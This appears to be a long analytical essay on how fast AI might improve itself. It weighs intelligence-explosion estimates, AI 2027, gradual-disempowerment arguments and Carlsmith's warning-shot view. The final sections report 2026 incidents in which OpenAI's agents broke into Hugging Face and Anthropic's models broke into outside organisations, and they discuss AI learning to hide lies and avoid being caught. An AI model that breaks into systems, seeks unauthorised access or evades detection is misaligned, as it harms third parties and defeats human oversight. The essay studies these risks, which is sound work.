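The philosopher David Thorstad thinks arguments for an intelligence explosion assume far too much growth. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of pharmaceutical research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because companies added enough labour and money to offset an eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of semiconductor research.

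These examples show that ideas get harder to find, but r already allows for that. An explosion depends on whether they get harder faster than the workforce grows, and Thorstad's own example of Moore's law suggests they don't. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21 doublings, while an eighteen-fold increase in effort is just over four, so r is about 5. Davidson's estimates for hardware, which Forethought cites, are similar at 5 to 7. There was no explosion because chips didn't do the research. If they could have designed and built their successors, returns like these would have been more than enough for one, despite the fall in productivity.

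Thorstad is more persuasive about how long such growth could last. Quantities that grow explosively for a while often level off, as world population did, and a high r today does not guarantee a high r after software has improved a millionfold. He therefore wants strong evidence that growth would be sustained before anyone takes the hypothesis seriously. Forethought agrees that r must eventually fall but sees no reason for the limit to lie just above human level, since humans were just the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science. That is reasonable, but we can only guess where the limit is. Davidson and Houlden report that Erdil and Barnett doubt a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

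Thorstad also asks what it means for intelligence to grow by some enormous factor. If machine intelligence had doubled every two years along with hardware, it would have grown 33-million-fold in fifty years, which doesn't fit any ordinary notion of intelligence. Software doublings have the same problem, because they measure how much work a given set of chips can do, and doubling the number of researchers doesn't make each one twice as clever. Using estimates by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Davidson and Houlden suggest that a millionfold gain in effective compute might turn 30,000 AI experts thinking at 30 times human speed into 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed. Each would surpass the best human researcher by about three times the gap between that researcher and a typical one at a leading company. If that is even roughly right, the explosion could fall well short of Thorstad's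 "orders of magnitude" in intelligence and still produce AI far more capable than people.

### Experiments, training runs and slow tests

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and copying the researchers does not produce more of it. Past estimates of r may therefore credit people with progress that came from larger computers. New hardware may also have kept making easy discoveries possible, because algorithms useless on small machines began to work on large ones. With a fixed stock of chips, no new discoveries of this kind would become available.

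Forethought replies that better software reduces the computing power experiments need. If an algorithm could train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI systems doing the research could also find bugs before a run starts and stop the run as soon as the answer was clear.

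These replies are stronger for some kinds of research than for others. Greater efficiency lets a company run an experiment of a fixed size with less computing power, but a test at the frontier by definition uses a large share of the available chips. If the most important ideas show their value only at full scale, a company with a million AI researchers still can't test many of them at once. In Davidson and Houlden's model, this is effectively not a hard limit, because additional thinking makes up for scarce computing power at a constant rate. If the two inputs count equally, a hundred times as much thinking with the same computing power would make research ten times as productive. But if thinking becomes a much worse substitute as experiments get scarcer, productivity will approach a ceiling however many researchers the company runs.

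Training also takes time, often several months for the most powerful models. If that time could never shrink, the loop could not keep speeding up indefinitely. Forethought thinks it could shrink. If algorithms became 30 times more efficient, a company might use a factor of 3 to shorten the next training run and the other factor of 10 to make the model more powerful. Repeating this would delay an explosion but not prevent it. Companies could also improve existing models with better tools and shorter rounds of training, and they would have a strong reason to, since a model that took two months to train might be obsolete by the time it was finished.

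Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes a more general argument about testing. He treats intelligence as skill in choosing which idea to test next. With probability b, a researcher spots the best idea available, and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction q of the ideas would work, the chance of choosing a good one is:

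b + (1 − b)q

If half of all ideas work, a superintelligent researcher with b = 0.9 succeeds 95 per cent of the time and an ordinary one with b = 0.1 succeeds 55 per cent of the time, so greater intelligence speeds up research only 1.7 times. If one idea in a hundred works, the speed-up is 8.3 times. It can never exceed 9 times, the ratio of the two values of b.

Intelligence therefore helps most when good ideas are rare. Luuk argues that in physical science, problems with few good ideas also tend to require slow experiments. A very intelligent system would run fewer unnecessary tests but would still have to wait for the necessary ones. In his simulations, even a researcher that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one.

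This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could invent new physical technology over a weekend. It is a weaker objection to the software loop, because Luuk makes an exception for purely digital work, where testing can be fast even when good ideas are rare. AI research falls somewhere in between, since a small program runs in seconds but a full training run is slow. Luuk's simulations also keep the time per test fixed, whereas Forethought's main reply is that software progress would reduce it. The limit of 9 depends on the values he chose. When he compared the superintelligent researcher with one that chose almost at random, the theoretical limit was 1,000 and the simulated speed-up reached 82.

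### AI 2027 as a fast loop

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, describes month by month how a fictional American company uses its AIs to build better ones. Its supporting forecast gives each stage a research multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress would be than with human researchers alone. The multiplier is 5 for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, 25 for one that matches the best AI researchers, 250 for one that far exceeds them, and 2,000 for a general superintelligence, which would make more than five years of ordinary algorithmic progress each day.

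The forecast depends less on r than Davidson's work does. It estimates how long people would need to get from one stage to the next, then adjusts for how much AI would multiply the pace of research. If a step would take human researchers ten years, a constant multiplier of 25 shortens it to about five months. The reasoning is easy to follow, but the predicted speed comes almost directly from the multipliers, which are judgements about systems that nobody has built.

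According to Davidson and Houlden, the median forecast in *AI 2027* allows eight months from the superhuman programmer to an AI that far exceeds human researchers, and five more to superintelligence in every field. They estimate very roughly that this amounts to ten years of progress in 13 months. Their own model gives about a 20 per cent chance of faster progress, so the forecast is aggressive by their standards but not outlandish.

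Its authors later graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. If the loop were slowed by the same proportion, it would take 20 months instead of 13, still less than two years. But even in the scenario, AI was contributing relatively little to research in 2025, so the grade is better evidence of when a loop might begin than of how fast it would run.

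### What companies measured in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

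These findings are compatible under Davidson's formula, though they may seem to conflict. Fully automating 26 per cent of research tasks would multiply research effort by between 1.35 and 2.5. Work that people still supervise should give a smaller boost. Doubling research effort would require AI to fully automate between 21 and 50 per cent of tasks, depending on how much more work it did than the people it replaced.

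This also makes the absence of a doubling less reassuring. The share rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, and most of the acceleration in the formula comes after the share passes 50 per cent. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering forecasts that put advanced AI far in the future once AI does 50 per cent of AI research. They also warn that companies may not want to be the only ones publishing such measurements, for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulation. Without a common standard, a figure of 26 per cent from another company could measure something quite different.

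Cunningham and colleagues also concluded in 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for an explosion. A paper by 22 authors that September tentatively extrapolated that AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame. Both could be right, since the loops could be weak now and strong in two years. But extrapolating how long AI can work on a project does not measure r, and a shortage of computing power could still hold up research when AI can automate those projects.

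### What researchers expect

In a 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent thought the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median respondent gave only a 10 per cent chance that machines would become vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of first matching them, and a 60 per cent chance within thirty years.

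So most researchers neither dismissed the feedback loop nor expected it to produce superintelligence almost at once. Their answers deserve only modest weight, because knowing how to build AI does not make someone an expert at forecasting it. Sarma and colleagues note that in the next survey, only one year later, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 13 years earlier.

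Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments about AI risk from Lex Fridman's podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about human extinction rarely disputed present facts and disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree on the current state of the technology and agree that extinction would be unacceptable, but they differ on how fast new abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. Better estimates of r would help with the disagreement about speed but would do little to settle the one about recovery.

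### Keeping people in the loop

A software explosion would be hard for governments to see. Many proposals for regulating AI would track chips or the size of training runs, and Forethought points out that both could stay the same while software improved rapidly. It recommends that companies measure their software progress and share the results with trusted outsiders. Companies could also promise not to exceed a set pace, such as five times the recent one, without better security and independent oversight. At five times the recent pace, software would improve as much during a six-month safety review as it now does in two and a half years.

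The transition might then be gradual because people chose to slow it. Forethought imagines people adding restrictions when progress seems too fast and removing them when it seems too slow, much as governments did with Covid lockdowns. Luuk finds that compulsory approvals slow the most capable systems disproportionately, because those systems lose little time to other delays. In his digital simulation, approvals cut the superintelligent researcher's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

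Davidson and Houlden assume no such delays. Their 60 per cent chance of three years' progress in one year applies to a company that never pauses to let people understand its results or check that its systems are safe. But companies have a growing incentive to skip those pauses as the loop speeds up. If research runs at 50 times its normal pace, a company that waits a week for approval gives up nearly a year of normal progress.

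## Three accounts of gradual change: a gentle singularity, a normal technology and a slow loss of control

Three accounts published in 2025 describe gradual change but disagree about where it leads. In June, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the takeoff had already started and that living through it would probably feel "impressive but manageable". His company is one of those that would lose ground by waiting. In April, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predicted that AI would change the economy over decades, as electricity did. In January, a group of researchers led by Jan Kulveit and Raymond Douglas described how people might lose control of their own societies without any machine seizing it.

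### Altman's smooth curve

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman keeps most of Kurzweil's premises but leaves out the calculations. He describes progress as a smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back. Existing tools help engineers build better ones, which he calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He expects people to merge with machines slowly, and thinks some will choose to "plug in" once brain–computer interfaces are good enough. He also shares Kurzweil's confidence that people get used to almost anything, giving the example of people who marvel that AI can write a beautiful paragraph and soon ask when it will write a beautiful novel.

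Smooth progress so far is weaker evidence that people will adapt than Altman's argument needs. If progress has a fixed doubling time, the next five years will multiply what machines can do by as much as the last five did, and people who coped before have some reason to expect to cope again. But Altman also says that AI may let researchers do a decade's work in a year, or even a month, which would make research 10 or 120 times faster. He also describes robots that build more robots and data centres that help build data centres. Progress could speed up this much and still be smooth, but his evidence that people can adapt comes from 2020 to 2025, when human researchers set the pace.

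Despite his essay's gentle title, Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear. But he thinks the world will get rich so quickly that governments can consider policies they never could before, and that people will find new things to do, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. He also thinks people have a lasting advantage over machines because they care about other people and not much about machines. A subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many modern jobs are fake, and Altman hopes future jobs will look just as fake to us.

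The Industrial Revolution is an awkward precedent because, although British workers eventually became much richer, their real wages grew very slowly for roughly the first half-century, and many handloom weavers never recovered their livelihoods. A preference for human company may protect some nurses' and entertainers' jobs, but we can't infer from it how many such jobs there will be or what they will pay. Koçak and colleagues compared Altman's remarks on employment with those of the investor Ray Dalio and found that both expect AI to eliminate jobs. The two men disagree about whether the gains will go to a few people and whether the labour market will recover without government help, both of which evidence could settle. They also disagree about questions of value, such as whether this kind of transition is desirable and whether one that benefits people on average still calls for government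 action, which evidence could not resolve.

Kurzweil relied on merging with the machines for safety. Altman instead wants developers to solve the alignment problem first, by which he means guaranteeing that AI systems work towards what people collectively want over the long term. He then wants them to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country has too much of it.

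Solving alignment before distributing superintelligence widely is a sensible order, but it is hard to follow if AI improves gradually. Altman writes that hundreds of millions of people already rely on ChatGPT, and that a small misalignment multiplied across them could do a great deal of harm. ChatGPT isn't superintelligence, but if each model is only slightly better than the last, a company never reaches an obvious point at which to stop distributing and finish solving alignment.

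Altman also has a lot to gain if readers believe him, because OpenAI sells the technology and a public that expects a manageable transition is more likely to buy it, invest in it and leave it lightly regulated. Even the sympathetic newsletter Faster, Please! calls him "hardly a disinterested observer" in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanks Altman for publishing his views but objects that he is trying to persuade people everything will be fine when, by default, it won't be.

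Altman's stake in the outcome doesn't make him wrong, but he offers no argument that developers will solve alignment in time. He ends by hoping that humanity will pass through superintelligence "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully". In July 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that he was already thinking about what comes after superintelligence.

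### From invention to use

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They reject both utopian and dystopian forecasts because these treat AI as something like a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the label allows for enormous effects.

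Their argument about speed depends on separating four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns it into a product. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product. Diffusion is the broader spread of its use, often after organisations and laws have changed to accommodate it.

In law, for example, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the subject, which language models are good at, and barely tests the judgement needed to prepare a legal filing. Someone still had to build a tool that lawyers could trust with a client's case. Then firms had to buy it and reorganise their work, and courts had to decide who was responsible when the tool invented a precedent.

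Building an application takes time because it has to work outside the laboratory. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself board games in hours, but learning by trial and error took more than two decades for self-driving cars, because engineers cannot let a car learn by crashing over and over. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing it had partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

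Adoption is slow because people have to change their habits. One study found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The study also estimated that generative AI raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people got about a quarter more done while using it.

Diffusion can take the longest. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electrification until engineers redesigned the whole layout around production lines, and managers then had to change how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

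Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the economic effects will be gradual however fast the methods improve. Interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. Although the disappointment seemed to support their position, they argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a single product should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading.

Their critics mostly accept that hospitals and law firms change slowly. But the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself and become capable enough to overcome the obstacles on which the slow forecast depends. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the dispute is over the assumption that each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one.

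That assumption is reasonable for medicine but weak for AI research. An AI company invents the model, turns it into a research tool and is the first to use it. It doesn't need an outside regulator's approval or a new factory layout, although a shortage of computing power may still slow it down. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that fast progress inside laboratories matters little, because benefits and risks both come mainly from deployment. But a company that lets a powerful system do its research has deployed it, and hardly any of the speed limits they describe apply there.

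### What the 2026 figures measure

Data from 2026 seem to support each side. The share of American firms using AI, measured by the same Census Bureau question, rose from about 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026.

Revenue grew much faster. OpenAI's annualized revenue exceeded $20 billion in 2025, according to its CFO (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). The Business Times reported that it had passed $40 billion by mid-August 2026 (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a single source quoted by Reuters (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*).

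| Figure | Change | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI | 18% to 22% in eight months | Firms that report using AI, however little |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | Over $20 billion in 2025, over $40 billion in August 2026 | Recent sales to all customers, scaled up to a year |
| US working hours that involve generative AI | 0.5% to 3.5% in August 2024 | How much of their work people do with it |

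The first figure counts firms regardless of how much they use AI, so a bakery that writes its menus with a chatbot adds as much to it as a bank that has automated its loan department. Revenue depends on how much each customer pays, and it includes sales to consumers and foreign companies. The number of American firms using AI can therefore grow by about a fifth while sales double, if existing customers use the systems much more or if new customers abroad start buying them. We can't tell from these two figures which matters more.

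The Census figure supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but less strongly than it seems to. If the odds that a firm uses AI keep growing at the same rate, half of American firms will use it in a little over three years and four-fifths in about seven. That would be quick compared with electrification, though two survey results are a poor basis for a forecast. However, starting to use a technology is easier than reorganizing around it, and many factories had electric motors long before anyone redesigned the building.

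OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in about $105 billion a year, which would be only a third of one per cent of American output even if all of it came from American customers. But if that revenue doubled every eight months, it would reach a tenth of today's American output in a little over three years. Very few businesses of that size have kept growing so fast. If these two do, it will be hard to keep calling AI's economic impact slow.

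Narayanan and Kapoor want to know how intensively people use AI and whether it assists workers or replaces them. Neither 2026 figure is the right measure of that, and an update of the 2024 estimate of working hours would be more useful.

### Resilience against restriction

Slow adoption doesn't protect against people who want to do harm, since a criminal can attack a hospital's computers whether or not the hospital has adopted AI. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), so their argument about misuse, unlike their argument about jobs, depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By their account, he agrees with them about employment but thinks AI's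 dangers are so unpredictable, even to its developers, that governments may have to stop companies from releasing some models.

Kapoor and Narayanan object that such restrictions rely on a single barrier. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have been very expensive, but they had a chance of working because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no comparable material. The main techniques are public, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. To maintain the barrier, governments would have to license new models and restrict open ones, and a discovery that made training much cheaper could still break it. A society that had relied on the barrier would then have few other defences.

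"AI as Normal Technology" favors resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments and companies can pay people who report software flaws, test the computer systems of schools and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whether or not an attacker used AI. There is also a precedent in automated tools that have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download them, but defenders made better use of them because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

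In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner opposes a strategy of restriction but accepts most of the fears behind it. She agrees that advanced AI could help terrorists attack infrastructure or release new pathogens, that some would try, and that a single success could be catastrophic.

Resilience and delay work better together, because a few months of restricted access can help a lot if defenders use them to fix flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They also admit their proposal's main weakness, which is that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. The American government has a poor record on all three, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order. Even a resilient society can recover only from harms that leave it able to act,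 and the same limit applies to Kurzweil's comparison with computer viruses.

The normal-technology account also assumes that people will keep control of the AI systems they use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a larger part of people's jobs. The obvious worry is that firms will stop paying for that work.

### A state that no longer depends on wages

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition will push companies and governments to give up that control. A company whose staff check every AI decision will lose to one whose staff don't, and governments that rely on human officials and soldiers will face the same pressure from rival states.

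Voting and spending would not always be enough for people to regain control. Societies serve people partly because they vote and buy things, but also because societies cannot run without them. For over a century, about 60 per cent of American output has gone to pay for labour. Consumer spending accounts for around 70 per cent, so firms mostly make things for people because people earn the money to buy them. Culture has depended on people too. Ideas that ruined the communities that held them tended to disappear with them, but an ideology that machines can spread among themselves would not need a human community to survive.

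The state is the clearest example of how this dependence could fade. Governments have needed educated workers to tax and willing soldiers to fight, which gave even selfish rulers a reason to build schools and grant political rights. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country whose government gets most of its revenue from a source other than taxing its workers, usually oil. Its rulers can pay off the army and the elite and take less notice of everyone else.

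Suppose a government taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 20 per cent while machines take over the work and output grows tenfold. The last row shows how much revenue the government would lose if it did something so unpopular that strikes and emigration cut total wages by a fifth.

| | Before automation | Partly automated | Almost fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
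| Wages | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| Tax from profits | 8 | 54 | 198 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 14% | 1.5% |
| Revenue lost if wages fall by a fifth | 14% | 3% | 0.3% |

The real contrast would be sharper, because a strike before automation would also eliminate much of the profits. Other restraints would weaken over the same period. Automated police would obey whoever controlled them, removing the chance that officers refuse to fire on a crowd. Better surveillance could also let a government break up protests before they grew.

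The people in this example could still be far better off. If the government handed out half its revenue in the last column, citizens would receive about 100, compared with the 60 they used to earn. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people are rich but no longer decide much. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

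Redistribution prevents poverty but makes the dependence worse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that no single AI or event causes this kind of failure, so managing it would largely mean overseeing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. A government that does this well becomes almost everyone's main source of income. It would then have power over its citizens, who would no longer have their old influence over the treasury.

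Oil states are an imperfect precedent. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so money that doesn't come from workers need not destroy existing institutions. But Norway still taxes wages and needs its citizens to staff its hospitals and army. No country has yet done entirely without its people's labour, so the prediction is hard to test or dismiss.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different doubt, pointing out that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. People would have many chances to interrupt a slow loss of influence, so anyone who predicts such a loss has to explain why people would let every chance pass. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a country that holds back will fall behind those that don't. This is plausible, but their conclusion then depends on governments failing to cooperate, which gradual AI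 progress does not guarantee.

### Failure that looks like success

People may also miss their opportunities because the figures look good. Paul Christiano, who expects a slow takeoff, explained in *What failure looks like* (2019) why he still fears one. Kulveit and colleagues quote his argument that machine learning will improve our ability to "get what we can measure", which could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". Developers train AI to raise scores that usually stand in for something harder to measure, and a more capable system gets better at raising the score whether or not the thing it stands for improves.

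Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report half of them. The police use AI to reduce the number of reports. An early system suggests better patrols, and burglaries fall to 900 and reports to 450. A stronger system finds that longer forms and endless telephone menus reduce reports much more cheaply. Victims now report only a quarter of burglaries, so reports fall to 275 even though burglaries rise to 1,100. The mayor sees a 45 per cent improvement on the original number of reports, although burglaries are up 10 per cent on their original level.

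A survey of victims would expose this trick. But if the department starts rewarding the system for good survey results, the survey will have the same problem. Altman's example of misaligned AI, the social media feed, is a mild case that already exists. The algorithm is good at keeping people scrolling, which earns the company money, but it does this by exploiting their short-term preferences at the expense of what they want in the long run. It already does what its owner asked, so making it more obedient to the owner would not help the user.

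A decline that looks gradual may still end abruptly. Christiano also warned that training, like competition in an economy, can produce "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence. These might come to dominate a system and then cause it to break down suddenly. *Dimensional Characterization* likewise describes small disruptions that wear a society down until one critical event triggers a catastrophe.

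### Ownership, votes and loyal machines

If machines produce most of the income, people could still receive it by owning the machines. Shares or a public fund would give them money without wages or having to ask a government for it. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's reply that owning capital didn't keep the English landed aristocracy in power during the Industrial Revolution. The aristocracy had most of the wealth at the start, but entrepreneurs overtook them.

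People can stay rich while losing influence, as the aristocracy did for a long time, and most would happily accept that fate. Suppose that people own half of an economy in which capital earns 20 per cent a year. They spend three-quarters of their return and reinvest the rest, so their holdings grow by 5 per cent a year, while the companies that own the other half reinvest everything. After twenty years people are 2.7 times as rich, but their share of the capital has fallen from 50 per cent to about 6. Ownership also lasts only as long as some authority enforces it. It protects people well against poverty, provided that they acquire it while they still have the power to insist on it, but only weakly against losing control.

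Voting seems more promising because a vote doesn't depend on what the voter produces. Pensioners do little paid work, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions. Voters could tax AI companies, keep people in command of the police, or ban machines from some jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to survive but decide less, as politicians turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, and AI increasingly shapes what voters read and believe.

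The case of the pensioners is weaker than it looks because they live among working relatives who expect to retire one day, and because people count their votes and carry out the results. Nobody knows how secure the vote would be if every voter were in their position. Still, the scenario gives no date on which elections stop working, so voters who became worried early could do a great deal.

The third protection would be AI delegates that faithfully serve their users, which Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose. A delegate could read a thousand-page bill overnight, tell its user how the bill would affect them, and negotiate with other people's delegates at machine speed. In a podcast argument that Koçak and colleagues analysed, Yann LeCun expects personal assistants to block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail, because the assistant would be at least as smart as the attacker.

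Loyalty to each user does not by itself solve a collective problem. If a shop owner asks her loyal AI delegate whether to replace her staff with AI, it may correctly tell her that she will go bankrupt if she doesn't, because her competitors are doing the same. When every owner follows the same good advice, all their staff lose their jobs. Delegates could help if they made it easy for millions of people to reach and enforce agreements that nobody would keep alone. To do that, they would need to do much more than obey. It would also work poorly if rich users could afford far better delegates, or if the company that supplied a delegate earned its money from someone other than the user.

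### When the extra time goes unused

A gradual transition gives people time to find out which account is right, but the early evidence can be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Machines that do only part of the work make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Once machines can do those tasks too, employers have no reason to pay a person more than a machine would cost.

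Kapoor and Narayanan say that ordinary growth, low unemployment and rising wages in supposedly threatened jobs persuaded Thompson that AI's economic effects are normal so far. The slow-loss account is also compatible with these facts at this stage. Measures of who is making decisions would distinguish the two accounts sooner. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount that AI systems spend without supervision, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow. If these measures stayed low for years while AI became much more capable, that would be strong evidence against the slow-loss account.

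Clear evidence may also come after people have lost much of their power to act on it. In the tax example, total wages have halved by the middle column, which would alarm any electorate, but by then the government gets only 14 per cent of its revenue from wages. Workers would have been in a much stronger position at the start, but the danger was still speculative then, and a politician who campaigned on it might have seemed eccentric.

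Delay also suits whoever profits from the change. Kulveit and colleagues note that the more value a limit on AI sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, so a rule that was easy to pass when AI was a minor tool becomes harder to keep as AI finds more uses. This is a reason to decide early who will own the systems and who will command the automated police. Kapoor and Narayanan reasonably object that precautionary rules have definite drawbacks, while the harms they are meant to prevent may never happen. The strength of this objection depends on the pace of change. A government that spends two years gathering better evidence loses very little if AI spreads over decades, but if researchers can do a decade's work in a year, as Altman thinks they might, it will be responding to technology that is two decades of research out of date.

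## The pauses of 2026 as a test of correction along the way

People who hope for a soft landing usually expect accidents on the way and rely on learning from them. For this to work, a system has to fail in a limited way and somebody has to notice. Engineers then have to find the cause, slow development while they fix it, and make sure the fix still works on stronger systems. Other companies have to make the same change before they have the same accident. In 2026 the leading AI companies attempted all these steps, with mixed results.

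### How a warning can go to waste

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses "correction" to mean that people notice and stop an AI system that is seeking power nobody meant it to have. This can be easy, as when a laboratory shuts down a system that tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, but it would be much harder if the system had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

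Carlsmith expects weaker systems to provide warning shots, which are harmful but limited incidents that reveal a danger while people can still correct it. Weak systems are easier to stop and worse at predicting when they will get caught. Early warnings also give researchers more time to work out what the incidents mean.

He thinks relying on such warnings is overoptimistic, even if progress is gradual. Recognizing a problem doesn't solve it, and some repairs only hide it. If developers penalize a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. Some developers may also press on because they see less danger than others do or because they want the profits, which puts pressure on more cautious competitors to follow.

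Carlsmith also expects warnings to become rarer as systems become more capable, whether or not anyone has made them safer, because a more capable system can better judge what it will get away with. The period of open misbehaviour could be short even if capabilities rise slowly, because an AI that understands why power is useful will probably soon understand why it should avoid getting caught.

But he doesn't think failure is inevitable. High-profile accidents led countries such as the United States to build less nuclear power, and societies have largely refused to clone humans. A frightening enough AI incident might likewise make governments accept bans they would never have considered before.

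### From the first break-ins to the latest delay

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. This closely fits Carlsmith's description of a warning shot, as his examples include systems that escape from contained environments and gain access to resources without permission. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Anthropic's own models had also broken into outside organisations during tests.

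| Event | Date in 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models start breaking into outside organisations | April | |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | |
| Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 16 July | 3 days after it ended |
| OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | 20 July | 7 days after it ended |
| Anthropic discloses intrusions at three organisations | 30 July | At least 3 months after the first |
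| OpenAI announces a two-week training pause | 18 August | 29 days after identifying its agents |
| OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run | 28 August | 10 days after the announcement |
| Anthropic reports that it paused its riskier training for several weeks | 31 August | 32 days after its disclosure |
| Another OpenAI model gets out, and a second pause begins | 20 September | 23 days after the restart |
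| The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | 8 days after the second pause began |
| OpenAI resumes training | 1 October | 11 days after the pause began |
| OpenAI announces that it has resumed | 23 October | 22 days after resuming |
| Anthropic tells investors that it has delayed its next model | 26 October | |
| Amodei announces the delay to the public | 30 November | 35 days after telling investors |

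The July dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from Fortune. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure. Anthropic described its summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and OpenAI gave the August restart date in *Path to Astra*. The length of the September pause comes from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

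Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the incident first and went public four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI has since set itself a much stricter standard. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the alert concerns a serious breach, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

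Anthropic's intrusions came to light even more slowly. If Anthropic had caught and published the first one within a week, OpenAI would have had about two months to check its own tests before July. Anthropic's disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face's, so the July incident may have prompted Anthropic to look.

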